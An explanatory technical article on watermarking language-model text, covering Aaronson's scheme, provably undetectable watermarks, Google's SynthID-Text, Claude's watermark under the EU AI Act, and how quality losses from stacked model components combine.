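In text written without the key, each term is an exponential variable with mean 1, so the average score equals the number of tokens, as *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) notes. For 100 tokens, the average score is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. In watermarked text, the software favours tokens with a high r. If it picks a token that had probability 1/n, that token's term averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 1.5 for a probability of one half and 2.9 for one tenth. If the token was certain, its term averages 1, as in unmarked text.

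A hundred choices like the one about the weather would score about 169 on average, nearly seven standard deviations above chance, but a hundred like "hill" after "The ball rolls down the" would score only about 105, which could easily be luck. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows like (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are) and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the length of text needed. In his 2022 lecture, he reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a prototype built by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner.

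### One response or many

The proof treats the rᵢ as new random numbers at every draw, but the company keeps the same key, so the software computes the same number whenever the same four tokens come before the same candidate. If a user sends one prompt ten times, the ten answers can be identical. Aaronson acknowledged this to Filan and suggested mixing in some genuine randomness, which would weaken the watermark.

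A fixed key can therefore do the same kind of damage as an unlucky red-green key on the film reviews, where every prompt ends the same way. Suppose the key gives "positive" 0.9 and "negative" 0.3 for every review. The software will answer "positive" whenever the model gives that word a probability above about 8%. Other keys would favour "negative", and each review gets the right mix of answers when averaged over all keys, but a company with one key would still get a badly biased classifier.

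Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, separate two guarantees that differ on this point. They define the distortion of a watermark as

max over prompts π of ½ Σₓ | Pr[Model(π) = x] − Pr_key[Wat_key(π) = x] |

Here Model is the original model, Wat_key is the watermarked one and x runs over all possible responses. The expression is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. A watermark is distortion-free if this distance is zero. The second probability is an average over keys, and each x is a single response, so the film classifier counts as distortion-free. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an image watermark that makes a model produce only pictures of dogs, all of them excellent. Anyone who judged the pictures one at a time would miss the lack of variety.

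Aaronson's scheme doesn't quite meet even this standard for long responses, because a phrase that recurs within a response produces the same numbers again. Christ and colleagues understood his guarantee to hold only if no two outputs share a run of tokens of a certain length. Using longer runs would make repeats rarer, but each edited word would then spoil more of the score. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem within a response by drawing their numbers from a long secret list and moving one place along it with every token. But Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, point out that the number of different responses to a prompt then grows only in proportion to the length of the list. This limit matters to anyone who wants twenty different slogans, or who has a model answer a problem many times and takes the most common answer.

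The stronger guarantee is undetectability, which means that no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked model from the unmarked one without the key, even after many prompts chosen based on earlier answers.

### The definition of undetectability

Christ and colleagues define undetectability through a guessing game. A program D, the distinguisher, can send any prompts it likes to two systems. One of them is always the original model. The other is either the original model again or the watermarked model with a random key, and D has to work out which. D outputs 1 for one verdict and 0 for the other. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient D,

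| Pr[D^(Model, Model)(1^λ) → 1] − Pr_sk[D^(Model, Wat_sk)(1^λ) → 1] | ≤ negl(λ)

The superscripts list the two systems that D can query. The secret key is sk, and the security parameter λ is, in their construction, the key's length in bits. The notation 1^λ means that D knows λ and may run for a time polynomial in it. The right-hand side is a negligible function, which shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as λ grows. So D gives almost the same verdicts with or without the watermark.

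In Zhao and colleagues' computational version of distortion-freeness, the distinguisher D receives only one response from the unknown system. Every undetectable watermark is therefore also distortion-free, but not every distortion-free watermark is undetectable. Wang and Shang list the red-green watermark, Aaronson's watermark and the one by Kuditipudi and colleagues as detectable.

### How to keep the random numbers fresh

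To build an undetectable watermark, Christ and colleagues needed random numbers that don't repeat from one response to the next. They could have fed a different label into the pseudorandom function for each response, but the detector would then need the label too. If the labels were successive numbers, the detector would have to try every number used so far. If they were random, the software would have to write them into the response, changing the text.

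Their solution is to use the opening of the response itself as the label, once it has become too unlikely to occur twice. To measure this they use empirical entropy, defined for a response x as

−log₂ Pr[Model(prompt) = x]

This is the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens the software actually drew. "Sunny" at 60% adds 0.7 bits, "foggy" at 10% adds 3.3 bits, and "hill" at 99% adds 0.01.

The entropy must be measured in the actual response, because an average over possible responses can be misleading. Christ and colleagues construct models that show this. For example, a model might stop immediately 99% of the time and otherwise write 10,000 random bits. Its average entropy is over 100 bits, yet 99% of its responses are empty and cannot contain a watermark.

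Their construction treats text as a string of bits. GPT-4 has 100,277 different tokens, so each one takes about 17 bits. The software then works as follows:

1. It draws each bit from the model's own probabilities with genuine randomness and keeps a running total of the empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ bits, it stores the text so far as the label r.
3. For every later bit i, it computes F_sk(r, i), where F is the pseudorandom function and the output is a number between 0 and 1. It writes a 1 if this number is at most pᵢ(1), the model's probability that the bit is 1, and a 0 otherwise.

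A uniform random number falls below 0.7 exactly 70% of the time, so the third step preserves the model's probabilities. If λ = 128 and each choice averages 1.3 bits, as in the weather example, the software would write about 100 tokens before the watermark begins.

The detector isn't given the label's length, so it tries every possible opening of the text as the label. For each one, it recomputes the later numbers and adds up ln(1/F) for every 1 and ln(1/(1 − F)) for every 0. Each unmarked bit adds 1 on average. The mark raises the expected total by ln 2, about 0.69, for every bit of entropy after the label. The detector reports a watermark if the total for the n remaining bits exceeds n + λ√n. Christ and colleagues show that the detector wrongly flags an unmarked text of L bits with probability at most L × (4/5)^λ.

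This threshold is very cautious. A thousand tokens like the weather example contain about 1,300 bits of entropy, which would raise the score by about 900. With λ = 128, the threshold requires a rise of over 16,000. A developer could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. This can't affect the text's quality, because the threshold isn't used to generate the text.

### Why two responses almost never share a label

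Suppose for now that F is a truly random function, which gives an independent number for every new input. The software writes the label with ordinary randomness, so the text up to the end of the label has the same distribution as in the original model. If the label is new, so is every number F gives after it, and the rest of the response also has the original distribution. The two models can therefore differ only if a label repeats.

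An attacker who asks the model to copy an earlier answer word for word is very unlikely to force a repeated label. The model gives each copied word a probability near 1, so the copied text adds almost no empirical entropy and the software keeps drawing normally. The software accepts a label only if its probability under the current prompt is at most 2^(−λ), so the chance that the t-th response repeats any earlier label is at most (t − 1) × 2^(−λ). With λ = 128, these bounds add up to about 10^(−15) over a trillion responses.

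In practice F is a pseudorandom function rather than a truly random one, so the proof has to assume that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers know how to build pseudorandom functions from them. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

### From a quality test to a broken cipher

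Now suppose someone had an efficient quality test on which the watermarked model did worse. Zhao and colleagues observe that the test would itself work as a distinguisher. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let the test give scores between 0 and 1, and let the watermark lower the average by ε.
2. Write a program D that sends the test's prompts to the original model and to the unknown system, scores both sets of answers and outputs 1 if the averages differ by more than ε/2.
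3. With enough answers, D is almost always right. For a loss of one percentage point, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) shows that about 370,000 answers from each system keep the error rate below 1%.
4. Now use D to attack the pseudorandom function. Take a black box that contains either F with a secret key or a truly random function. Run the watermarking software with the box in place of F, and let D compare the result with the original model.
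5. If the box is truly random, D finds no difference, because labels almost never repeat. If the box contains F, D finds the loss. So D reveals what is in the box, which no efficient program should be able to do.

A quality test that found the loss would therefore break the pseudorandom function. The argument covers tests that nobody has thought of yet as well as existing benchmarks. It also covers tests that look at many answers together, such as a count of how many different slogans a model produces. And because D compares averages under one fixed key, good keys can't make up for bad ones. At most a negligible share of keys could cause a loss like the film classifier's. (Christ and colleagues' own scheme would leave that classifier alone anyway, since a one-word answer never has enough entropy to start the mark.)

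### The guarantee for one component in a stack

Christ and colleagues prove their theorem for any function that takes a prompt and the tokens so far and returns probabilities, so it also covers a model with safety training and standing instructions.

An output filter runs after the watermark is applied, and a developer can treat the filter and the quality test as one longer test. The filter is also an efficient program, so the same argument shows that the longer test can't detect the watermark. The definition also covers conversations, where each new prompt includes the model's earlier watermarked replies, because it allows prompts that depend on earlier answers.

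The result is an attribution guarantee, a stated bound on how much of a loss one component can have caused. Let w be an undetectable watermark, S any set of other components that don't use its key, and Q any quality measure between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can compute from the outputs. Then, for all but a negligible share of keys,

|Q(S) − Q(S ∪ {w})| ≤ negl(λ)

Adding the watermark causes practically no loss, whether it is used alone or with any other modifications. Its interaction with them is therefore also practically zero.

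In the invented example near the start, safety training and an output filter together lowered the score from 80 to 75. If the developer then adds an undetectable watermark and measures 73, the two-point drop must come from chance, a programming error or some other change made at the same time. The developer doesn't have to test the watermark with every combination of the other components.

The guarantee extends to safety. An undetectable watermark can't measurably weaken a model's refusals or make it over-cautious, because an efficient program could detect either change by counting refusals. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* describes damage that could only come from a watermark that changes the outputs detectably. A distortion-free watermark gives a much weaker guarantee, which covers only the average score of single responses across possible keys, most of which the company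 will never use.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds only against efficient tests. Christ and colleagues prove that someone with unlimited computing time could detect any useful watermark by collecting a modest number of responses and trying every possible key. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so this hardly matters in practice. The formal statement also doesn't cover ratings by people, because people aren't programs. But it seems safe to rule out that readers would reliably prefer the unmarked text, because D could then use their ratings to break a cipher.

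The theorem compares only the texts, so the developer has to measure any delay or extra computation separately.

The tester must also lack the key. If the company publishes it, anyone can run the detector, and the watermark is no longer undetectable. Christ and colleagues point out that quality still doesn't fall, as long as its definition doesn't depend on the key. Aaronson and Filan discussed other drawbacks of publishing the key. Someone cheating could keep changing a text until the detector no longer flagged it, and a rival could write something horrible and watermark it to incriminate the company.

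The condition on the key also applies to later components. Filan suggested to Aaronson that the watermark could double as an off switch, so that a model would shut down when it read strongly watermarked text. Such a switch would have to use the key. Adding the watermark to a stack that contained the switch could cause a large loss, because a user might shut the model down by pasting in one of its earlier answers. A filter that blocks watermarked text would cause the same problem. In both cases, the loss would come from an interaction between the watermark and the other component, which the guarantee otherwise excludes.

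Predictable text leaves little room for a watermark. Aaronson's example is a list of the first 200 prime numbers, where only the spacing and formatting could vary. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme with few false alarms marks a noticeable share of responses with at most t bits of empirical entropy, someone can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. At 10 bits that might be thousands of queries, which is feasible, but 128 bits would require far too many. An undetectable watermark therefore leaves short or predictable answers unmarked rather than lowering their quality. A company that had to mark those answers too would have to give up the guarantee that the watermark is undetectable.

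Finally, the proof applies to the algorithm, and a developer's code may implement it incorrectly. Lecture slides from UC San Diego in autumn 2025 report that only about half of the student groups who had to implement the Gumbel watermark for DNA sequences did it correctly. The common mistake was in the detection score, which would not affect quality, but a mistake in the sampling rule would. If a programmer picked the token with the largest rᵢ × pᵢ instead of the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), the weather probabilities would change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 74%, 24% and 2%. That is close to the effect of lowering the temperature to 0.5. The text would still read well, so the error could go unnoticed for a long time. Developers still need to test their code, but the guarantee gives them something precise to test, namely whether the code draws tokens with the right probabilities and avoids reusing its random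 numbers.

### Schemes that survive more editing

Christ and colleagues' detector needs a long unbroken stretch of the original text. In the version above, that stretch has to start at the beginning of the response. Christ and colleagues also give a version that restarts the process whenever enough new entropy has built up, so that the detector can use any sufficiently unpredictable stretch. But if someone changes one word in every sentence, the labels no longer match and the watermark is lost.

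Several later schemes tolerate more editing and remain undetectable. Mazor, Morgan and Pass reviewed them and added their own in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026). Most of these schemes use a pseudorandom code, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024. An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string that is still recognisable after part of it has changed. In a pseudorandom code, that string also looks random to anyone without the key.

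The software steers the text towards the code's bits as far as the model's probabilities allow. Suppose the model gives the next bit an 80% chance of being 1. If the code's bit is 1, the software writes 1. If the code's bit is 0, it writes 1 with a probability of 60%. The code's bits look like fair coin flips, so the overall probability of writing 1 is 80%, the same as the model's.

| Scheme | Edits it can survive | Entropy it needs | Assumption |
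|---|---|---|---|
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) | Cutting out a long unchanged passage | Can be very low per token if the passage is long enough | One-way functions |
| Christ and Gunn (2024) | Random replacement of just under half of the bits | Grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size | Learning parity with noise is hard |
| Golowich and Moitra (2024) | A very large share of insertions, deletions and replacements chosen by an attacker | Grows with the security parameter | A special kind of pseudorandom function, and a very large vocabulary |
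| Mazor and colleagues, first scheme | Random replacement of just under half of the tokens | One bit in a fixed share of the tokens | Learning parity with noise is hard |
| Mazor and colleagues, scheme for arbitrary edits | A small fixed share of edits chosen by an attacker | One bit in a fixed share of the tokens across the whole text | A newer conjecture about "permuted codes" |

Learning parity with noise is the problem of recovering a secret string of bits from many sums of randomly chosen bits of the string, each labelled only as odd or even, when some of the labels are wrong. Mathematicians believe this problem is hard. The added robustness makes the proof depend on that assumption, which is stronger than assuming only that one-way functions exist.

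The entropy column matters more for ordinary text. The logarithm of GPT-4's vocabulary size is about 17 bits, and a token has that much entropy only if every word in the vocabulary is equally likely. The 2024 schemes need slightly less, but their requirement rises with this logarithm. The weather example has only 1.3 bits. Mazor and colleagues reduced the requirement to a single bit in a fixed share of the tokens, whatever the vocabulary size. Their definition of random replacement is also closer to real editing, since it lets an editor swap randomly selected words for synonyms.

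Wang and Shang write of the earlier undetectable schemes that "none of them remains practical". They object that Christ and Gunn treat the errors in a text as random bit flips, and that Golowich and Moitra's scheme needs a vocabulary that grows with the security parameter. Wang and Shang offer two schemes. One is undetectable if a variant of learning parity with noise is hard, but they present it only as theory. The other has no proof of undetectability, but it is practical. It checked a 256-token text in about 8 seconds, compared with 34 minutes for their faster version of Kuditipudi and colleagues' method.

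Christ and colleagues prove that anyone who can make a model continue a text of their choosing can remove any undetectable watermark. The user asks for one token, adds it to the prompt and asks for the next. Each reply is too short to hold a watermark, and the number of requests grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Christ and colleagues also describe a user who asks for an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which breaks up the runs of tokens that their detector needs.

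## Does the proof cover the watermarks now in use?

The proof of undetectability doesn't cover the text watermarks that Google and Anthropic use. Google's scheme, SynthID-Text, has a weaker guarantee, which applies to single responses. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text but hasn't published the settings. The weaker guarantee and Google's own tests make a noticeable loss in ordinary chat unlikely, but on some tasks a developer still can't rule out the watermark as the cause of a loss.

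### A tournament between words

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how SynthID-Text works. Like Aaronson's rule, it leaves the network alone and acts only when the software picks a token:

1. The software feeds the last four tokens and a secret key into a hash function.
2. From the result, it computes a row of bits, usually 30, for every candidate token. Each bit is 0 or 1, and without the key the bits look like coin flips.
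3. It draws a large number of tokens from the model's own probabilities, with repeats, and pairs them at random.
4. In each pair, the token with the higher first bit goes through. A coin flip settles ties.
5. The winners form new pairs, the second bit decides those matches, and so on until one token remains. The software adds that token to the text.

Thirty rounds would take 2³⁰ draws, about a billion for every token, but the software can instead calculate what each round does to the probabilities. Let G be the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1 in this round. A token with probability p can enter a match as either of the two draws. If its bit is 0, it loses to every 1 and wins half its matches against other 0s, so it leaves the round with probability 2p × ½(1 − G), or p(1 − G). If its bit is 1, it beats every 0 and wins half its matches against other 1s, which gives p(2 − G).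 Writing g for the token's own bit, both cases come to

p × (1 + g − G)

Here are three rounds for the model that has written "Tomorrow will be", with invented bits:

| Round | Words with a 1 | sunny | mild | foggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | mild | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| 2 | sunny, foggy | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| 3 | mild, foggy | 40% | 43% | 17% |

With this key and these preceding words, "mild" is now the most likely choice, but other keys would favour other words. Each bit is 1 for half of all keys, so g and G both average ½, and the factor 1 + g − G averages 1. Any number of rounds therefore preserves the probabilities when averaged over keys. Dathathri and colleagues call this single-token non-distortion.

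The result depends on having exactly two tokens in each match. With three, a single round would change the weather probabilities to an average of 57.9%, 31.2% and 10.9%, so the most likely word would lose a little probability to the other two. Dathathri and colleagues call this the distortionary setting and recommend it only where detection matters more than some loss of quality. Google deployed the two-token setting.

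Someone with the key detects the watermark by recomputing the bits for every token and averaging them. Unmarked text averages about one half. In the weather example, the first round raises the average bit of the chosen word to 0.635. Later rounds add less because the earlier ones have already narrowed the choice of words.

Dathathri and colleagues also note that RLHF can make a model's choices more predictable, which leaves less randomness for a watermark to use. Safety training could therefore weaken the watermark without either one further affecting answer quality.

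### When the same words come round again

If the same four tokens appear twice, the software computes the same bits twice. Within one response, this can trap the model in a loop of repeated phrases. SynthID-Text avoids this by keeping a list of the four-token runs it has already used and drawing the next token without the watermark when a run comes up again.

The guarantee that Dathathri and colleagues can prove depends on how long the software keeps the list. If it clears the list after each response, a single response has the same distribution, averaged over keys, as it would without the watermark. If it keeps the list for K responses, the guarantee covers those K responses together. Longer lists weaken detection and need more computation. They set K to 1 in most of their experiments and acknowledge that this reduces the variety between responses.

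An unlucky key can still bias the film-review classifier toward "positive" for every review. The software could prevent this by never clearing the list, but then it would stop marking common phrases altogether.

The table compares this setting with an undetectable watermark.

| | SynthID-Text with K = 1 | Undetectable watermark |
|---|---|---|
| One response | Distribution unchanged, averaged over keys | No efficient test finds a change |
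| Many responses under one key | Can lose variety or share a bias | No efficient test finds a change |
| Detection without the key | Possible, by repeating a prompt | Infeasible |
| Losses a developer can rule out | A lower average score for single responses across all keys | Any loss that an efficient test could find |

The lack of a guarantee for many responses matters less in long texts, because the biases at different positions mostly cancel out as the four preceding tokens change, even under a single key.

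### Twenty million responses

Google also tested the watermark on real users. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of queries to a watermarked Gemini model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, and collected about 20 million responses. Users' thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and their thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

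Most of the studies described earlier added one component to a bare research model. Google measured the additional loss of quality from putting its SynthID watermark in Gemini, a finished product, with whatever training, filters and instructions it already had. According to Zhao and colleagues, SynthID is the only watermark whose quality was tested at close to the scale that companies use for their own models.

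The precision is harder to judge. Dathathri and colleagues write that both differences lay well within the 95% confidence intervals, but they don't give the intervals' width or the number of ratings, and most users probably rated nothing. If users rated one response in a hundred and 80% of the ratings were positive, the test could easily have missed a change of a third of a percentage point. The rates are also puzzling. Dathathri and colleagues describe both as shares of all thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If they calculated them separately for each model, the two shares would add up to 100%, so any rise in one would equal the fall in the other.

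Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a crude measure. Users see one answer with nothing to compare it to, so a slightly worse word will rarely change their rating. They also can't notice that other people are getting the same answer. An average over all of Gemini's traffic could hide a serious loss on a rare task, such as classification with an unlucky watermark key.

In a smaller experiment, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT, a small Google model, side by side for 3,000 questions that called for an explanation. They found no significant difference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Automatic benchmarks showed none either.

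The watermark slows generation slightly. On Gemma 7B-IT, it raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%, and the percentage should be smaller on larger models. The slowdown can be larger with speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues offer two methods for this case, one that keeps the full speed but may weaken the watermark, and another that may slow generation to preserve it.

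### Claude's watermark and the law behind it

Anthropic explained its plans in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (14 August 2026). The company describes its method as a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between words. It says that the watermark has no practical impact on quality, costs users nothing extra and contains no information about them. As evidence, it cites Google's two experiments with human raters and its own unpublished tests, in which it saw no effect on content, creativity or readability.

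Anthropic compares the method to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of from dice. If they start at a randomly chosen digit, the game is as fair as it would be with dice, but someone who knows pi could later recognise the moves. The analogy works for a single game, but a watermark can reuse its numbers. That is like starting every game at the same digit, and the players would soon notice that the moves repeat.

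The legal duty comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which, as quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, requires AI output to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The Act doesn't prescribe a method, but Zhao and colleagues point out that one of its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mentions watermarks and cryptographic methods as possible techniques.

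The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic signed in July 2026 along with about 190 others. Google also signed, as Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. The rules took effect on 2 August, with a transition period for older systems. According to a summary by the analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the code covers texts of more than 200 tokens. Companies must forbid users from removing the mark, and the mark should survive ordinary processing such as copying and translation.

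These requirements may help explain why companies haven't chosen an undetectable scheme. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme would leave about half of a 200-token text like the weather example unmarked, and light editing could remove the mark from the rest.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide and says this is because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now use the watermark, including several released long before the law took effect.

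### Was there an original text to spoil?

John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, objected that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close, but a careful writer would choose between them. Gruber argued that a watermark must sometimes make the best word less likely and a worse one more likely, so the text must get worse, if only slightly. 404 Media quoted a similar complaint from the journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis, that Anthropic treats words as interchangeable.

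Aaronson replied in the comments on his own blog that Gruber had misunderstood how these models work. The software draws each text from a probability distribution, Aaronson wrote, so there was never an original document for the watermark to damage. Mowshowitz conceded that Gruber's intuition would be right if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, because any mark would then make the answer at least marginally worse. But even without a watermark, the software chooses at random between words like "leaped" and "jumped."

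In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber accepted that models draw words at random and that this improves their prose. But he argued that the watermark's randomness, unlike the ordinary kind, serves a purpose other than improving the text and so probably makes it a little worse. He said he was open to being proved wrong, but expected that the companies would have published examples if they could.

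A watermark doesn't necessarily make text worse just because it serves a purpose other than quality. If "mild" comes up 30% of the time, the text is equally good whether the number that picked it came from an ordinary generator or from a secret key. Comparing many watermarked and unwatermarked answers could show whether a watermark lowers quality. Individual examples can't, because two unwatermarked answers differ from each other in the same way.

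Gruber's original argument holds for some watermarks. He described the red-green scheme, which changes the probabilities even when averaged over keys and caused measurable losses in tests by Ajith and colleagues. He was wrong to apply the argument to SynthID-Text with two tokens per match. Google encouraged the confusion by writing, in a public description that Daring Fireball quotes, that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores". That is true for any one key, as the weather table shows, but the average over keys stays the same.

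Aaronson also slightly overstated his case when he replied that users can't detect the difference between pseudorandom and truly random choices. That holds only while the pseudorandom numbers are fresh, which neither his own scheme nor SynthID-Text at K = 1 guarantees when a user repeats a prompt. Gruber's worry about the wording of each answer is mathematically unfounded, but watermarking could still reduce the variety across many answers.

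The watermark has little effect on any word the model is nearly certain of, whether in code or prose. Anthropic remarked that it marks less of Claude's code because code has to be exact. Gruber also drew support from this remark, arguing that good prose has to be exact too, but the watermark doesn't give code special treatment.

### A change made for somebody else

Gruber objects to any change that doesn't serve his own needs, whether or not it affects quality. He would reject even a harmless mark if the company applied it without his consent and kept the means of checking it to itself. Siegler, another technology writer, called it an awful precedent for a company to manipulate its product this way, especially if users don't notice.

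Like the commenter on Aaronson's blog, Mowshowitz answered that companies already make many changes that don't serve the customer. People ignore them until one becomes visible. He also rejected a comparison with the copy protection on games and films, which often makes the product worse for people who paid for it.

This reply shows that the watermark is nothing unusual, but users may still have a right to object to it, and measurements can't settle whether they do. Someone who wants a say in what a company does to their text could reasonably want a say in the other modifications too.

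### What an outsider could check

Anthropic's claim that only the source of the randomness has changed is precise enough to test. To know how far the proof applies to Claude, an outsider would need the following details:

- **The number of tokens in each match.** With two, each token keeps its probability on average. With more, it doesn't.
- **The length of the run of preceding tokens.** Shorter runs repeat more often.
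- **How long the software remembers the runs it has used.** This decides whether the guarantee covers one response or several.
- **The number of keys and how often they change.** More keys bring a customer's experience closer to the average over keys.
- **The results of the internal tests.** These should include the tasks, the number of responses and the confidence intervals.

None of this would require Anthropic to reveal a key. Google has published an implementation of SynthID-Text and the data from its side-by-side test, so anyone can repeat that work on an open model.

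Independent testers have so far concentrated on removing watermarks. In August, Search Engine Journal reported on tests in which heavy paraphrasing could remove a mark, but the tester used other systems because Anthropic hadn't published its detection method. No outsider seems to have published a comparison of watermarked and unwatermarked Claude text. Anthropic has since given some regulators, journalists and independent researchers access to its detector, which helps them find the mark but doesn't give them an unwatermarked version of Claude for comparison.

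Researchers may still be able to compare marked and unmarked answers. Anthropic warns that six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or certain other sampling settings from their defaults. If the watermark disappears at a temperature only slightly different from the default, a researcher could collect both kinds of answers from nearly the same model and use the detector to confirm which are marked. Repeating a prompt for a one-word answer several hundred times at each setting would then show whether the watermark reduces variety.

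OpenAI may soon make it easier to compare marked and unmarked text. It already uses SynthID to mark images and audio. In July 2026 it said it was working to extend marking to text, and on 5 October it announced that it was doing so in the EU. If it leaves text unmarked elsewhere and otherwise serves the same model, researchers could send identical prompts from inside and outside the EU and compare the answers.

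## When do small losses add, overlap or multiply?

Small losses add if the modifications harm different tasks, and overlap if they harm the same ones. If ten modifications shift the same weights in the same direction, the total loss can be ten times the sum of the separate losses. In a long task, a tiny loss at each step can multiply into a large one. Testing each modification alone doesn't show which will happen, so a developer also has to know how the modifications act.

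### Marginal losses always add up

Suppose a developer adds n components one after another, and let Sᵢ be the set of the first i. The total loss is then

L(N) = [Q(S₀) − Q(S₁)] + [Q(S₁) − Q(S₂)] + … + [Q(Sₙ₋₁) − Q(Sₙ)]

The marginal losses along any one order add up to the total loss, Q(∅) − Q(N), provided the developer uses the same quality measure throughout. This is because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

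This is an identity and can't be used to predict the total loss, because the developer can't know the last marginal loss without testing the full stack. To predict the total from separate tests, the developer has to assume that each component causes the same loss whatever else is in the stack. In the invented example of safety training and an output filter, that assumption would predict a loss of 3 points instead of 5. Ten components have 1,024 possible combinations, and testing the baseline and each component alone covers only 11 of them.

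### Ten components that each spoil 1% of tasks

Suppose that each component spoils a fixed share of the tasks that the baseline gets right. The full stack fails one of these tasks if at least one component spoils it.

| Which tasks the ten components spoil | Total if each spoils 1% | Total if each spoils 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All the same ones | 1% | 10% |
| Independent selections | 9.6% | 65% |
| No task in common | 10% | 100% |

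The middle row is the multiplicative rule. A task survives each component with a probability of 99%, so it survives all ten with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. For small losses this is almost the same as adding, because two components rarely break the same task. Ten components form 45 pairs, and both components in a pair break about 0.01% of the tasks, so adding the losses counts only about 0.45 percentage points twice. If each component loses 10% of the tasks, the double counting is far too large to ignore.

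Failures of safety components probably overlap more than independent failures would, since the components tend to fail on the same sensitive questions. Suppose that 5% of harmless requests resemble harmful ones, and that each of ten components spoils the answers to a fifth of those and to no others. Each component then spoils 1% of the answers to harmless requests, so adding the losses gives 10%. If their failures are independent within the sensitive group, the ten components together spoil only 4.5% of the answers, but these make up 89% of the answers to sensitive requests.

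The limits of 1% and 10% hold only if combining components neither causes new failures nor fixes existing ones. If each of the 45 pairs spoiled 0.1% of tasks that neither component would spoil alone, the total could rise by up to 4.5 percentage points. But a standing instruction to answer medical questions could prevent some of the refusals that safety training causes, in which case the two together would spoil fewer tasks than safety training alone.

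### How far the responses can move

A developer can limit the total without knowing which tasks fail by measuring how much each component changes the distribution of responses. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q limits the change in any score f between 0 and 1. The average score changes by

Σₓ (P(x) − Q(x)) f(x)

where x runs over all possible responses. This is largest if f is 1 wherever P is larger than Q and 0 everywhere else, and the sum is then exactly the total variation distance. If the distance is 0.03, no test marked out of 100 can lose more than 3 points on average. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give this as one reason to compare language models by total variation.

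Distances also obey the triangle inequality. If P₀ is the baseline's distribution and Pᵢ the distribution with the first i components, and d is the distance, then

d(P₀, Pₙ) ≤ d(P₀, P₁) + d(P₁, P₂) + … + d(Pₙ₋₁, Pₙ)

Ten steps of 0.01 can therefore move the responses by at most 0.10, whether or not the components are independent. The total can be much smaller. If one component changes the weather probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to 50%, 40% and 10%, and the next changes them back, each step has a distance of 0.1 but the distance from start to finish is zero.

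In general, the developer has to measure each step with the earlier components in place. Output filters are an exception, because they only process finished text. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) uses the fact that putting two distributions through the same process can't move them further apart. So if safety training alone moves the responses by 0.04 and the filter alone moves them by 0.01, the two together move them by at most 0.05.

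That is consistent with the invented example, in which separate losses of 2 and 1 points became 5, because distance counts every change in the text, including changes that don't lower the score. An added warning, for example, does no harm until a filter reacts to it. The total loss of 5 points requires only that the two distances add up to at least 0.05.

A developer who can see the model's probabilities can estimate the distance fairly easily. The developer draws responses x from one system, calculates each response's probability under that system, P(x), and under the other, Q(x), and averages the larger of 0 and 1 − Q(x)/P(x). By Hoeffding's inequality, about 6,600 responses are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.02 with 99% confidence. Numerical noise in the probabilities makes this harder. Price and colleagues also compared two programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, on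 identical weights, and they warn that such programs can produce meaningfully different distributions from the same model. A developer who changes the serving software between two tests could therefore mistake the software's effect for a component's.

### From one token to a whole response

Some components change each token's probabilities only slightly. Zhao and colleagues note that red-green watermarks cause little distortion to individual tokens, but that long responses may suffer more. If the distance for the next token is at most e in every context, the distance for a response of T tokens is at most

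1 − (1 − e)^T

The proof imagines the two systems writing side by side:

1. As long as both have written the same text, their distributions for the next token differ by at most e.
2. One can link their random draws so that they pick the same token with a probability of at least 1 − e, while each system keeps its own probabilities. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation*, a 2025 paper on faster image generation, uses this technique, which mathematicians call maximal coupling.
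3. The two systems therefore write the same T tokens with a probability of at least (1 − e)^T.
4. The distance between two distributions can't exceed the probability that linked draws from them differ.

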